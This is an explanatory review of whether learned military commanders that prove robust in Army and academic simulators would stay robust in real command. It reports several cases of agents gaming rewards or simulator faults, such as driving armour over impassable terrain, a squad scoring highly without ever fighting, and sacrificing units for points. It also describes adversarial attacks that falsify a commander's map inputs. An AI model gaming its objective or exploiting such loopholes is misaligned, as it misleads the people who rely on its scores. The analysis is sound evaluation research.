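# Does a learned commander's robustness in simulation predict its robustness in real military command?

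## What it means for a simulated commander's robustness to carry over

Command and control, or C2, means directing military forces by understanding the situation, making decisions, and issuing and adjusting orders. Researchers in the US Army and at universities have trained AI agents to do part of this work in simulated battles. Such an agent, or learned commander, gives orders to simulated units and improves by trial and error over thousands of fights. Some researchers report that their agents win with fewer casualties than human players or rule-based programs. Others have measured how well agents keep performing when something disrupts the battle or the agents' information about it.

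It is an open question whether any of this predicts how an AI system would fare in real command. No known public study compares a learned commander's record in simulation with its record in operations, so the evidence has to come from related cases. Readers need some vocabulary to judge those cases.

### Command, plans and games

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) describes command and control as a designated commander's use of authority to direct forces towards a mission. The Army's manual has the same definition, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. In the Air Force's account, the commander continuously cycles through understanding, visualizing, deciding and directing. Visualizing means picturing the desired end state and a way to reach it. A learned commander does only part of this.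 It receives the situation as numbers and returns orders, but people chose the desired end state beforehand, when they wrote the rule for scoring the commander.

The main product of planning is a course of action (COA), a plan stating which units do what, where and when. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023), staff officers build one by analysing the terrain and other conditions, predicting the enemy's plan, and playing their own draft against that prediction. They have time to consider only a limited number of drafts, and can try each against only a few enemy plans. Small units have the least time. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), a US Army Cyber Institute project to build a planning tool for junior leaders, allows at most six hours for a usable answer. Machine planners are appealing in large part because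 a computer can try far more plans in six hours than a lieutenant can.

Appleget (2019), in *Wargaming and Combat Modeling for Analysis*, uses Peter Perla's definition of a wargame, in which no real forces move and human players' decisions both shape events and respond to them. A closed-loop simulation plays out the whole battle without human players, so programmers have to write the decisions in as rules. One of Appleget's examples is to attack whenever the odds are better than three to one. Army analysts judged such rules too simple to rely on alone, so they had people fight out the alternatives in a wargame, picked one course of action, and scripted it into the simulation. Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* illustrates what the script leaves out with a comparison to soccer, where an accurate model of how the ball moves explains very little about the game.

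A learned commander runs inside a simulator at machine speed, but it learns its behaviour from experience instead of following hand-written rules. This removes the crude script from only one side. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) trained one such agent in a modified version of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II, against an enemy that still followed either a fixed script or the game's built-in program.

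### From reward to policy

Reinforcement learning is training in which an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. At each step the simulator presents a state, for instance the positions of friendly and enemy soldiers. The agent picks an action, such as a move or a shot, and receives a reward, which is just a number. Its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward from each moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

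$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common value and the one Corbett uses, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. An untrained policy acts more or less at random. Training makes actions that lead to larger discounted totals more likely, and after enough battles something that looks like tactics can emerge without anyone having to teach the agent concepts such as flanking.

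The policy can be small. In the work by Dabholkar and colleagues, it is a neural network that takes in a picture of the map and a list of facts about the units, and outputs eight numbers for one group of units at a time. Two of the numbers determine whether the group attacks or does nothing, and the other six determine which of nine map sectors it attacks.

The reward defines what the agent is trained to pursue. For a fight between two squads of about ten soldiers each, Corbett gives +5 for destroying the enemy squad and −5 for losing one's own, +0.45 for each enemy killed and −0.50 for each friendly soldier killed, plus tiny amounts for moving closer or bumping into obstacles. Under these values, which look sensible, a policy that destroys the enemy squad but gets nine of its own ten soldiers killed earns 5 + 4.5 − 4.5, or +5, leaving aside the movement terms and the discount. That counts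 as a clear success and scores far better than never making contact.

Training a learned commander takes more battles than any army could stage. Goecks and colleagues say that training usually requires millions or even billions of samples. Their StarCraft II setup ran 12,800 battles a day, or 8 million training steps, and they still found it too slow because their agents needed over 40 million steps. At that rate, training one satisfactory agent takes about 64,000 battles. In the early battles the policy acts nearly at random, so fighting them for real would cause mass casualties.

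Testing robustness also requires a simulator. Nobody can rerun a real battle with a different commander, enemy or weather, or with a third of the radio reports missing. These changes are easy to make in a simulator, which is why claims about robustness come from simulation.

### Robust to what, and where

The word "robust" on its own is close to empty. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute, takes its definition from an international standard: the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Everything depends on which circumstances. A testable version has to name three things: the model $M$ in which the agent fights, the set of disturbances $D$ together with how often each one occurs, and the score $J$. Robustness is then the expected score,

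$$R(\pi; M, D) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}\,[\,J(\pi, M, d)\,].$$

To measure a commander's robustness, a tester runs many simulated battles, each with a disturbance drawn for that run, and averages the scores. This average can change with the simulation model, the disturbances or the scoring method, even when the commander's policy stays the same. A robustness claim that can be checked therefore specifies both the disturbance and the setting, as in "robust to late reports in this simulator".

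Disturbances differ in kind as well as in size. Some change what the agent observes. Dabholkar and colleagues point out that battlefield information may be noisy because of how sensors collect it, or false because the enemy has tampered with it. They study perturbations, which are changes to the observation whose size stays under a budget, ε. Other disturbances change the world itself, such as mud that slows the tanks or an enemy missile with a longer range. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collects earlier definitions, several of which concern uncertainty about the environment, and widens them to cover uncertainty in all the information an agent receives. Testing against one kind of disturbance gives no assurance about the other, so an agent that copes with noisy sensors may still fail against the longer-ranged missile.

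Robustness can also be measured by either the average or the worst case. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a common convention in the technical literature and defines the robust score as the score in the worst model of a set fixed in advance. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) objects that this is too pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary, and prefers an expectation over the set. The objection seems fair for weather and faulty radios. In war, though, part of the environment is an adversary, and an average over random faults poorly predicts what happens when an enemy picks the most damaging one. The expected score is still the most convenient general definition, provided that $D$ includes an enemy who chooses which faults to cause.

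The same mathematics partly addresses transfer, meaning whether a result obtained in simulation also holds in the real setting. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) starts from a model, which may be a simulator of a real system, and allows the real environment to differ from it by up to a stated limit. A policy built this way is protected against every environment within that limit, but computation within the simulator cannot establish whether real combat is one of them.

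### Level and ranking

Robustness can carry over from simulation to the field in level or in ranking. If the level carries over, a system that suffers four losses in simulation will suffer about four in the field. If the ranking carries over, the more robust of two systems in simulation will also be the more robust in the field, whatever the absolute numbers are.

In an invented example, a tester runs two commanders, Alder and Birch, through the same simulated battle while a third of the reports on enemy positions arrive late. Alder loses four units on average and Birch loses seven. The table compares this result with three possible outcomes in the field.

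| Setting | Alder's losses | Birch's losses | Does the level carry over? | Does the ranking carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 4 | 7 | | |
| Field, if the simulator is accurate | 4 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Field, if the simulator understates everyone's losses | 9 | 15 | No | Yes |
| Field, if the simulator is wrong in a way that favours Alder | 9 | 7 | For Birch only | No |

If a simulation's error affects two commanders equally, their robustness scores will be wrong, but their ranking may still be right. An error that favours one commander can reverse the ranking, and a small error is enough when the scores are close. When two simulated scores are three units apart, the ranking is guaranteed to be right as long as each score is less than one and a half units from its true value.

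The two claims support different decisions. A buyer choosing between Alder and Birch needs only the ranking, but a general deciding whether to use either needs the level, because nine lost units may be more than the present human staff would lose. Researchers often have good reason to rely on comparison. *Brittle by Design?* (2026), which trains agents to coordinate firefighting missions in a simulator, bases its evidence of learning on the rising training curve and the agents' advantage over random tactics, and explicitly not on the absolute score. It then tests the agents in a scenario they never met in training. This is harder than repeating the old scenario, but it is still a simulation, so it tests transfer between simulated fires and leaves open whether the agents' performance would transfer to real ones.

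"Sturdier" also needs a definition. Suppose Alder loses one unit when all reports are on time and four when some are late, while Birch loses six and seven. Birch's performance is steadier, so it would seem to be the sturdier one under NIST's phrase about maintaining a level of performance. But Alder still loses fewer units when reports are late, and the expected score is based on those total losses, which are probably also what matters to the soldiers in those units. Studies report both quantities, and the two can rank the same pair in opposite orders. Roboticists have ways to measure how far two such rankings agree.

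### Four links between the simulator and the field

The robustness claims at issue come from learned commanders in three Army simulators. Alder's robustness in simulation shows that it will be robust in the field only if four conditions hold. The simulator's outcomes must match those of combat. The disturbances in the test must match those the system will meet. The score must measure what matters to commanders and under the law. And the agent must behave the same within a staff of people and machines as it does alone.

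Simulators leave out much of combat. Corbett's prototype simulates a fight in a mock village at the Army's National Training Center, but its soldiers can't enter the buildings or take cover in them. He considers the results shallow but useful for estimating things like movement times. This fits the standard meaning of validation, which NIST defines as confirmation that something meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A simulator may be accurate enough to estimate movement times but not casualties. Learning adds a further problem because training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including exploiting its mistakes. Goecks and colleagues found an early agent driving armoured vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. A scripted opponent won't exploit such an error unless someone programs it to, so the error can help the learned commander alone and distort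 which of the two ranks higher, as well as how well they score. Comparisons of combat models with real battles test how closely simulators match combat. Robots and aircraft that engineers have run both in simulation and in the real world allow similar tests where measurement is easier.

A tester can include only disturbances that he or she has thought of and can program. An enemy is not limited to these and has every reason to look for the case that the tester missed. Deliberate attacks on a simulated commander and on programs that play the board game Go test whether robustness to the tester's disturbances extends to an opponent who is looking for weaknesses.

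A high score may not mean an outcome a commander could accept, as the squad that wins with one survivor shows. Goecks and colleagues share this concern because their policies will sacrifice units if that raises the final reward. They penalise losses but find the penalty hard to balance against the other goals. Neither their reward nor Corbett's accounts for civilians, so a plan that endangers a village can earn the same reward as one that spares it. Air Force and Army experiments with AI planners, and simulated crises in which language models make the decisions, test whether a commander could accept the decisions that perform well on the chosen measure.

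The last requirement, that the agent behave the same inside a staff, is easy to overlook because simulated forces do what they are told. Goecks and colleagues set up their friendly units not to fight, even in defence, without a specific command. Air Force doctrine calls for more initiative from human subordinates, who may modify their assigned tasks to achieve what the commander intends. The doctrine also includes personnel, facilities, communications and procedures in the C2 system. A real order passes through all of these, and people can delay, question, misread or improve it on the way. Evidence on this requirement comes from the use of AI decision support in operations.

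Most of today's command systems are also decision support, meaning software that offers information, targets or plans and leaves the decision to a human commander. Many use language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can read reports and draft plans in prose. Corbett gives the example of Thunderforge, a US project that uses them to plan for a whole theatre of war. The agents in the early Army experiments were small reinforcement learners with a handful of permitted orders. A disturbance for such an agent might be a slightly altered map image, while for a language model it might be one false sentence in an intelligence summary. A limit on pixel changes can't describe that kind of disturbance.

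## Learned commanders in three Army simulators

The US Army's research laboratory began training artificial commanders in October 2019. Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021) give two reasons in *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*: fighting on land, in the air, in space and in computer networks at once may outpace a human staff, and China, according to credible reports, was pursuing AI for command decisions and wargaming. The laboratory wanted AI-enabled command systems by 2035. In the first year of this work, it produced two agents for the same invented battle, each in its own simulator. The squad planner that Corbett later built in a third Army simulator had a different kind of problem.

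### One riverbed, two simulators

Military experts at the Captain's Career Course in Fort Benning, Georgia, wrote the battle scenario, TigerClaw. An armoured task force (the Blue Force) has to cross a dry riverbed, or wadi, destroy the defenders (the Red Force) and seize an objective so that the division's main attack can pass through. Vehicles can cross at only a few points, so a large part of the problem is deciding where to cross and with which units. *COA-GPT* (2024), a later study on the same map, lists 16 Blue units, nine of them armour, and 17 Red units, mostly mechanised infantry.

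The laboratory first rebuilt the battle in StarCraft II, using the game's science-fiction units to represent real ones, such as a light vehicle called a Hellion for mechanised infantry. It took weapon ranges from public sources and unit speeds from the exercise's written orders. Goecks and colleagues estimated how much damage each unit could do and take, aiming for a fight that would challenge both sides. Most units had a single weapon, though a real company carries several kinds. Blue earned 10 points for each crossing of the wadi and each Red unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat across the wadi and each of its own units destroyed.

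The agent trained for 8,000 battles against a program that follows hand-written rules. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 40 million steps that Goecks and colleagues say in the same paper their agents needed. At the laboratory's rate of 625 steps per battle, 8,000 battles make only 5 million steps, unless each of the 20 copies training in parallel fought 8,000 battles. After training, the agent played the battle 100 times and a human played it 10 times. The agent's average reward was slightly higher than the human's, and it lost fewer units.

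OpSim, the second simulator, is a planning tool that connects to command software the Army already uses. One run of TigerClaw represents about eight hours of fighting, so the 212,000 battles that the OpSim agent fought in 44 hours would have taken more than 190 years in real time. It was compared with a set of rules that military experts had written from doctrine. Over 100 test battles, the learned commander lost an average of about 0.4 units and destroyed 8.4 enemy units, while the rules lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. The learned commander sent only its most lethal units, tanks and fighting infantry, into contact and kept the vulnerable ones away. In an earlier run of 175,000 training battles, Narayanan and colleagues had seen losses fall from about 4 to 0.5, so the result did not depend on one lucky training run.

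| | StarCraft II version | OpSim version |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | 20 map images and 13 other numbers | 17 features, such as position, ammunition and perceived enemies |
| Orders it can give | Select, move, patrol or attack, with a point on the map | 12 simple orders, such as move forward, halt or call for fire |
| Reward | ±10 for crossings and for units destroyed | ±1 for units destroyed, ±0.5 for units damaged, −0.01 per km from the goal at every step |
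| Training battles | 8,000 | 212,000 |
| Rival | One human, 10 games | Doctrinal rules |
| Own units lost | Fewer than the human | About 0.4, against 4 |
| Enemy units destroyed | No figure published | 8.4, against 5.4 |

### What the casualty figures measure

A casualty in these experiments is a unit of platoon or company size, so a loss of 0.4 means two units destroyed in every five battles. The results don't include the number of soldiers killed in either the destroyed or the surviving units.

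The averages also come from repeated runs of one battle. The researchers froze the OpSim policy when its training reward peaked and tested it on the scenario it had trained on. In StarCraft II the runs differ very little. The game is mostly deterministic, according to *COA-GPT*, and the randomness in TigerClaw comes mainly from weapon speed. Goecks and colleagues report no test results for different terrain, different forces or a new enemy plan. In the robustness formula, the set of disturbances $D$ therefore contained little besides the simulator's own randomness. The casualty figures measure how well an agent does in a battle it has trained on thousands of times. They are decent evidence that reinforcement learning can find a good plan for a known battle, but almost no evidence about robustness.

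The laboratory was aware of the gap. Narayanan and colleagues set three questions for the project, including how agents would cope with details they had never encountered. Goecks and colleagues still called it an open question how varied the training battles should be. Dabholkar and colleagues later corrupted a commander's observations in the same scenario.

The comparison with a human is weaker still. It rests on one player and ten games, and the same laboratory got the opposite result a year later. In *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022) trained agents on TigerClaw with the same learning algorithm for about 112,000 battles, fourteen times as many as in the earlier study. The human lost 2.80 units on average and destroyed all 17 Red Force units. Agents trained in the ordinary way lost between 11.22 and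 13.57 of their 16 units.

Only one agent came near the human's performance, and its training relied on a recorded human game. The researchers first started the agent close to the end of that game, where it needed only a few good moves. Once its scores from there were similar to the human's, they moved the starting point back, and they repeated this until the agent played from the beginning. With a picture of the map as its input, this agent lost 2.94 units, nearly as few as the human, but destroyed only 13.17. An agent trained the same way but given a list of numbers instead of the picture lost 10.66 units.

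Between the two studies, the researchers changed the agent's inputs and cut its choice of target from a 64-by-64 grid to nine sectors. The second human may also have been a better player than the first. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, and the published results don't show which did. Still, the ranking of human and machine reversed even though the game, scenario and laboratory stayed the same. A buyer who relied on the 2021 result would have chosen a learned commander, but in 2022 the learned commander lost at least four times as many units as the human.

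### Loopholes and sacrifices

The agent that drove armour across impassable terrain shows most clearly how much an agent can gain from a simulator's fault. Goecks and colleagues don't specify which ground it crossed, but the wadi was the key obstacle on the map, and a force that could ignore it would not have to plan a crossing. Its casualty figures might look excellent. The researchers warn that such faults often go unnoticed during training and are found only when someone studies the finished agent's behaviour. They also consider this useful, because an agent that finds loopholes helps programmers to close them.

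A wrong damage value is harder to spot in a replay than tanks rolling through a ravine. In the StarCraft version, an agent that learned which units beat which was learning the researchers' own estimates, which they had chosen to keep the fight even. OpSim raises a similar doubt, because its rule-based commander destroyed about 1.4 enemy units for each one it lost, while its learned commander destroyed 21. Better tactics may explain the difference, but so may a weak rule-based commander or an unrealistically safe way of using tanks that only the learned agent had found. The averages can't separate these explanations, and only real battles can show how far off a simulator's damage figures are.

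Games may be especially prone to this. Goecks and colleagues summarise a study in which Walsh and colleagues rated ten games and ten command processes on features such as tempo and the randomness of outcomes. Walsh's group concluded that real tasks differ greatly from many of the games in which researchers develop and demonstrate AI, mostly because the games have fixed, well-defined rules that AI agents regularly exploit.

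The reward can mislead even in a flawless simulator. Under the StarCraft rules, a Blue unit gains 10 points for crossing the wadi and 10 for destroying a Red unit, and loses 10 if it is then destroyed. It therefore ends with +10 points, while a unit that waits safely on the near bank gets none. This supports Goecks and colleagues' concern about sacrificed units. The OpSim reward also penalises delay, and ten steps spent 10 kilometres from the goal reduce it as much as the loss of one friendly unit. The OpSim agent nevertheless lost very few units, so a crude reward doesn't always produce crude behaviour, though it does nothing to prevent it.

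*COA-GPT* used GPT-4, a language model, to plan TigerClaw. The model wrote one order for each unit at the start, and the units followed those orders to the end. Working from text alone, it earned more reward on average than any of the laboratory's reinforcement learners, but it also lost more of its own (Blue) units than they did. After two rounds of human comments, its best version scored only 3.4 percent below a human expert, who lost the fewest units.

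### A squad that stops short of the enemy

Corbett's prototype, AGAMOTTO, scored well without doing any of its mission. The mission was "attack to destroy", which means reducing an enemy force until it can no longer fight. Two ten-man squads fought each other in the mock village, inside a simulator called RIDE. Training ran at 50 times normal speed on a single desktop computer costing \$4,000 to \$5,000, because a small unit in the field can't count on more computing power. The agent's only inputs were its own coordinates and the expected coordinates of its objective. The full reward rule follows.

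| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (battle ends in success) | +5 |
| Own squad destroyed (battle ends in failure) | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Closer to the enemy | +0.002 per decision |
| Farther from the enemy | −0.0008 per decision |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Battle reaches 5,000 steps | 0, and the battle ends |

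After the first full training run, the squad never destroyed the enemy. To find out why, Corbett ran an ablation, retraining with one element changed each time.

| Training run | Average reward | Minutes | Enemy kills per battle | Own losses per battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 229 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No bonus for exploring ("curiosity") | 8.20 | 155 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 209 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
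| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 212 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Part of the kill and loss rewards removed | 2.04 | 211 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Every run finished well within the six hours that Corbett allows for a usable answer. In three of the runs, the squad collected between 7.75 and 8.66 points per battle without killing or losing anyone. Corbett attributes this to training that settled early on a locally good path and missed better ones that a human leader might plan.

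The reward table suggests what that path was, although this is an inference from the published numbers and not something Corbett claims. With no kills, the only positive entry left is the +0.002 for getting closer. If every one of the 5,000 steps counts as a decision and brings the squad nearer, approaching alone earns

$$5000 \times 0.002 = 10,$$

while destroying a ten-man squad earns $5 + 10 \times 0.45 = 9.5$. To reach the averages in the table, the squad would have to move closer on about 84 to 90 percent of its steps and fall back on the rest. Falling back costs less than half of what approaching pays. A squad that paced forwards and backwards for the whole battle would still collect 3 points and finish where it began.

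Fighting is riskier under the same scoring. A squad that wiped out the enemy but lost two of its own men would earn 8.5 points for the fight, plus any points earned on the way. The squad in the shorter-horizon run averaged 8.66 points without effective fire.

These totals can't be the whole explanation, because training discounts later rewards. At Corbett's discount factor of 0.99, even an endless stream of +0.002 rewards is worth only $0.002 / (1 - 0.99) = 0.2$, so a squad within range of an enemy it could beat would gain far more by attacking. More likely, the early squads moved almost at random, seldom won a fight and were penalized for each soldier lost, so training never gave them a reason to close the remaining distance. Discounting also reduces the 9.5 points for a victory 400 steps away to less than 0.2. In earlier work that Goecks and colleagues review, Boron and Darken had found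 that the discount factor could affect which principles of war a simulated force followed. Corbett also mentions in his text a small penalty for every step of the mission, which his table doesn't list. Such a penalty would lower the maximum reward for approaching.

The one run in which enemies died earned 2.04 points, while a run in which none died earned 8.66. Corbett had changed the reward rule for the run with enemy deaths, so this difference does not show that the reward punished fighting. The other four runs shared the same reward table, and the squad with the highest reward among them never fought.

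A robustness test scored in the same points would have made things worse, because it would have rated a squad that never comes into range as extremely robust. Such a squad would score the same even if the tester gave the enemy better rifles or twice the men. Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is probably not enough for planning at this level. He proposes starting training from the human leader's plan and improving on it, but he has not yet tested this.

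A Dutch group has since found the same gap between score and behaviour in an agent designed to take orders. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for MicroRTS, a small strategy game, to follow 16 commands, each with a measurable test of success. By the end of training it passed the test for the command OFFENSE 79 percent of the time. Pass rates alone did not show which commands changed the agent's behaviour, but replaying games from the same moment with different commands did. Under OFFENSE the army stood on average 46.3 percent of the way to the enemy's base, compared with 46.9 percent under the reference command, DEFENSE. OFFENSE had no visible effect, and during training the agent had mostly received it in situations where the test was easy to pass.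 Other commands did work. When the researchers ordered heavy units, every new military unit was heavy, while under the reference command none were.

### Away from the home simulator

The Army laboratory had one scenario running in two simulators, so it could have trained a commander in StarCraft II, tested it in OpSim, and checked whether its casualties stayed low. This test of transfer would have been inexpensive, since it needed no soldiers, vehicles or training ground, but Goecks and colleagues do not report one. Moving an agent between the simulators would have required writing a translation, because one agent took in map images and the other a short list of features, and they gave different kinds of orders. A simpler test would have been to train commanders by the same several methods in each simulator and see whether the methods ranked in the same order.

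The nearest published equivalent concerns attacks on computer networks rather than ground combat. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved attacking agents from one network simulator to another without retraining them. One agent won 99.1 percent of its attempts in the first simulator and 47.4 percent in the second. Another won 60.5 percent in the first and 45.2 percent in the second. The gap between them shrank from almost 39 points to about 2, which the researchers treat as a tie. Some skill carried over, since a random policy won 0.2 percent. But scores in the first simulator were nearly useless for choosing between the two agents in the second.

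Researchers have tried a partial version in air combat with *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for long-range fights. One frozen policy flew five models of aircraft for 960 battles each. It kept useful tactics across all five, as long as each aircraft had its own matching low-level controller. All the battles took place in the same simulator against the same rule-following opponent, so the test varied the aircraft but not the simulator's errors.

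Later work also complicates the claim that learned commanders beat scripted ones. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, Black and Darken (2025), of the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab and the Naval Postgraduate School, write that reinforcement learning in combat simulations for wargaming "has yet to surpass the performance of human or hard-coded agents". They argue that it does well in small battles but often poorly in larger ones. Their experiment put six or nine units a side on a board of 100 hexagons and awarded points for damage done and cities held. A scripted commander averaged −0.9 points against a copy of itself. A reinforcement learner that controlled every unit averaged −603 against the same script. A hybrid, in which a learned manager chose where each group of three units should go and scripts controlled their movement and shooting, averaged +490.

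The tasks may explain why this result differs from the OpSim one. The OpSim agent trained on a single battle, while each of Black and Darken's agents had to learn ten randomly generated battles and was still improving when it reached its training limit. However, Goecks and colleagues describe an air-defence commander by Sun and colleagues that won more often than human experts, both against fixed attacks and against attacks with random routes and formations. These results suggest that a learned commander can beat rules or people on a task it has practised enough, and that the amount of practice it needs grows quickly with the size and variety of the battles.

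Black and Darken tested the hybrid on the same scenarios it had trained on, so even its success doesn't show how it would do on unfamiliar ones. Its average score also ranged from 13 to 692 points over five training runs. Each run had its own set of scenarios, so some of the spread reflects harder battles rather than worse learning. Still, with a spread that wide, the average from one training run is a weak guide to the next.

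Leenders and colleagues ran another easy test, changing the opponent. They compared their command-following agent with an ordinary reinforcement learner on twelve opponents, six of which neither agent had met in training. The ordinary agent won all 100 games against TMA, a competition winner that both had trained against, and the command-following agent won 95, a difference small enough to be chance. But the ordinary agent won only 1 percent of games against RAISocketAI, the strongest opponent and new to both, while the command-following agent won 34 percent. When the two agents played each other, the command-following agent won 97 of 100 decided games. Testing against TMA alone would therefore have suggested that the two were equal or that the ordinary agent was better.

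These results come from one training run per method on one map. Unfamiliar opponents weren't always a problem, since both agents won at least 96 percent of their games against four of the six new ones. The ordinary agent lost nearly every game to RAISocketAI but won about 55 percent against obiBotKenobi, the second-strongest new opponent. Neither of those two programs was designed to look for the agent's weaknesses.

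## Deliberate attacks on a simulated commander and on Go programs

An enemy in war looks for weaknesses, unlike the scripts and competition programs in the tests so far. Dabholkar and colleagues, of Purdue University and the Army Research Laboratory, placed an attacker between the simulated battlefield and the commander, where it could alter the information the commander received. Other researchers trained opponents to beat programs that play the board game Go. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human, but these opponents found mistakes in their play that a human amateur would avoid.

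### False maps in StarCraft

Dabholkar and colleagues used two battles in the StarCraft II simulator. In TigerClaw, the riverbed crossing, the learned commander attacks. In NTC, named after the Army's National Training Center, it defends Fort Irwin against a Red Force scripted to hunt it down. NTC gives points only for destroying enemy units and keeping one's own, not for crossing terrain.

The researchers trained commanders for both battles with two algorithms, A3C and PPO. A3C runs many copies of the agent in parallel, and each copy regularly passes what it has learned to a shared network. PPO limits how far any one update can change the policy, which makes training steadier. The PPO agents trained for about 134,000 battles and the A3C agents for about 376,000, all without interference.

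The attack rests on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can intercept the commander's observations and change them before they arrive, for instance by taking over battlefield sensors. The second is that the attacker knows the commander's whole neural network, and so can calculate which small changes would do most to push the commander away from the order it would otherwise give. The budget ε caps the change to any single value, whether a pixel of the map picture or one of the 287 numbers describing the units and the state of the battle.

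Over 100 battles, the median reward usually fell steeply at an ε of only 0.05 or 0.08. Larger changes did more damage, but with diminishing returns. With small changes, rewards varied widely between battles, so an attacker could not count on ruining a particular one. Dabholkar and colleagues chose 0.1 as the best compromise between doing damage and avoiding notice. They use sample maps to support the claim that the changes are hard to notice, but report no trial in which people tried to spot the changes.

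At that level, the PPO commander in TigerClaw could no longer fight effectively. Without interference, it destroyed most of the Red Force in the first 100 steps. Under attack, it kept sending units to parts of the map with no enemy, and some groups moved back and forth around a single spot until Red killed them. Its aircraft, which the researchers consider crucial to winning this battle, strayed off course and finished with 2 percent of their health, compared with 77 percent for Red's aircraft.

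In the defensive battle, the attacked commander retreated towards the bottom of the map instead of pursuing the enemy, so its units rarely fought and its casualties were only slightly higher than usual. But the Red Force survived in much better health, and Blue finished in better shape than Red in far fewer battles. A tester who counted only friendly casualties would have concluded that the attack hardly mattered. Casualty figures were misleading in the same way for Corbett's squad, which had perfect figures because it never fought.

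When the attacker made small changes to the map picture alone, the reward fell almost as far as when it changed every input, while small changes to the 287 numbers alone had little effect. The picture has 65,536 pixels to alter and shows the terrain and troop positions, so it would be sensible to protect it first.

### Sturdy because badly trained

The attack did little to one commander, the A3C agent in TigerClaw, even with changes larger than 0.1. But this agent also earned much less reward than the PPO agent when there was no attack. To separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of poor training, Dabholkar and colleagues stopped training another PPO agent after 1 million steps, when it was earning about as much as the A3C agent. This PPO agent resisted the attack about as well, which suggests that the algorithm was not the reason for the A3C agent's resistance.

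They then sampled 10,000 random alterations of a fixed observation, all within the 0.1 limit, and looked at how the agents' outputs changed. The poorly trained agents mostly gave the same output. Their orders barely depended on the details of what they observed, so false details had little effect.

A well-trained commander has to react to enemy positions, and an attacker can exploit that. But a competent commander need not be this fragile, because it should respond when an enemy battalion moves but has no need to respond to a faint pattern of altered pixels. Dabholkar and colleagues offer the link between good training and vulnerability as a hypothesis, and two weak agents on one map are little evidence for a stronger claim.

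The finding matters more for how people score robustness. To compare algorithms, the researchers used relative reward, the mean reward under attack divided by the mean reward without one:

$$R_r = \frac{R_a}{R_b}$$

They treat a higher value as a sign of more robustness. Some invented numbers show how this can mislead.

| Commander | Reward without attack | Reward under attack | Relative reward |
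|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, well trained | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Dogwood, half trained | 80 | 72 | 0.9 |

Dogwood is a worse choice than Cedar because it earns 28 points less under attack and 120 less otherwise, even though it is much more robust by relative reward, the share of a commander's performance that survives an attack. Birch, the steadier commander in the earlier example, was also the worse choice. An enemy deciding whether to attack might want to know the relative reward, but a buyer needs the rewards themselves.

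The ratio also depends on where the scoring puts zero. Suppose one commander falls from 200 to 150 and another from 50 to 35. Their relative rewards are 0.75 and 0.70, so the first appears more robust. If both receive an extra 100 points per battle, the first falls from 300 to 250, or 0.83, and the second from 150 to 135, or 0.90. The order reverses even though the battles are unchanged. When totals are negative, which is possible under the Army scoring, the ratio can exceed 1 even though the commander did worse. A commander that falls from −50 to −100 gets a relative reward of 2.

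Dabholkar and colleagues found that the A3C agents had slightly higher relative rewards than the PPO agents under small changes and lower ones under large changes. They declined to say which algorithm is more robust, and noted that the PPO agents received higher rewards in both battles when nobody interfered.

### How much of this would happen in the field

The test may exaggerate the danger, because few enemies would have both a live connection to the commander's data and a copy of its network. An enemy with that much access might have simpler options, such as deleting its own tanks from the commander's map. According to *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI systems in laboratories where they controlled the data and could see inside the AI, so the results don't necessarily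 show how well the attacks would work in operations. The simulated units also obeyed every order at once, whereas a human staff might have questioned the order that sent the helicopters to an empty corner of the map.

In other ways the test was too gentle. Dabholkar and colleagues chose their method of attack over stronger ones to save computing time. It pushes the commander away from its preferred order at each moment, without planning ahead or picking the most harmful alternative. The Red Force followed a fixed policy, so it never adapted to exploit the confusion. The test included no jamming or late reports.

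There were also no decoys, and a limit on ε can't describe them. If an enemy parks an inflatable tank in a field, the sensor records what is there and nobody alters the data, so the perturbation is zero. The commander may still send a company to attack the decoy.

The results also provide little evidence about ordinary faults, because a calculated change can do far more harm than a random one of the same size. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari and Cerutti, 2023), partly funded by the Army Research Laboratory, studied random errors. Its agents use a reward machine, a kind of flowchart that tracks the agent's stage in a mission and moves on when a detector reports some event. Nodari and Cerutti trained ten agents on each of two toy tasks until they always succeeded, then corrupted the event reports at random.

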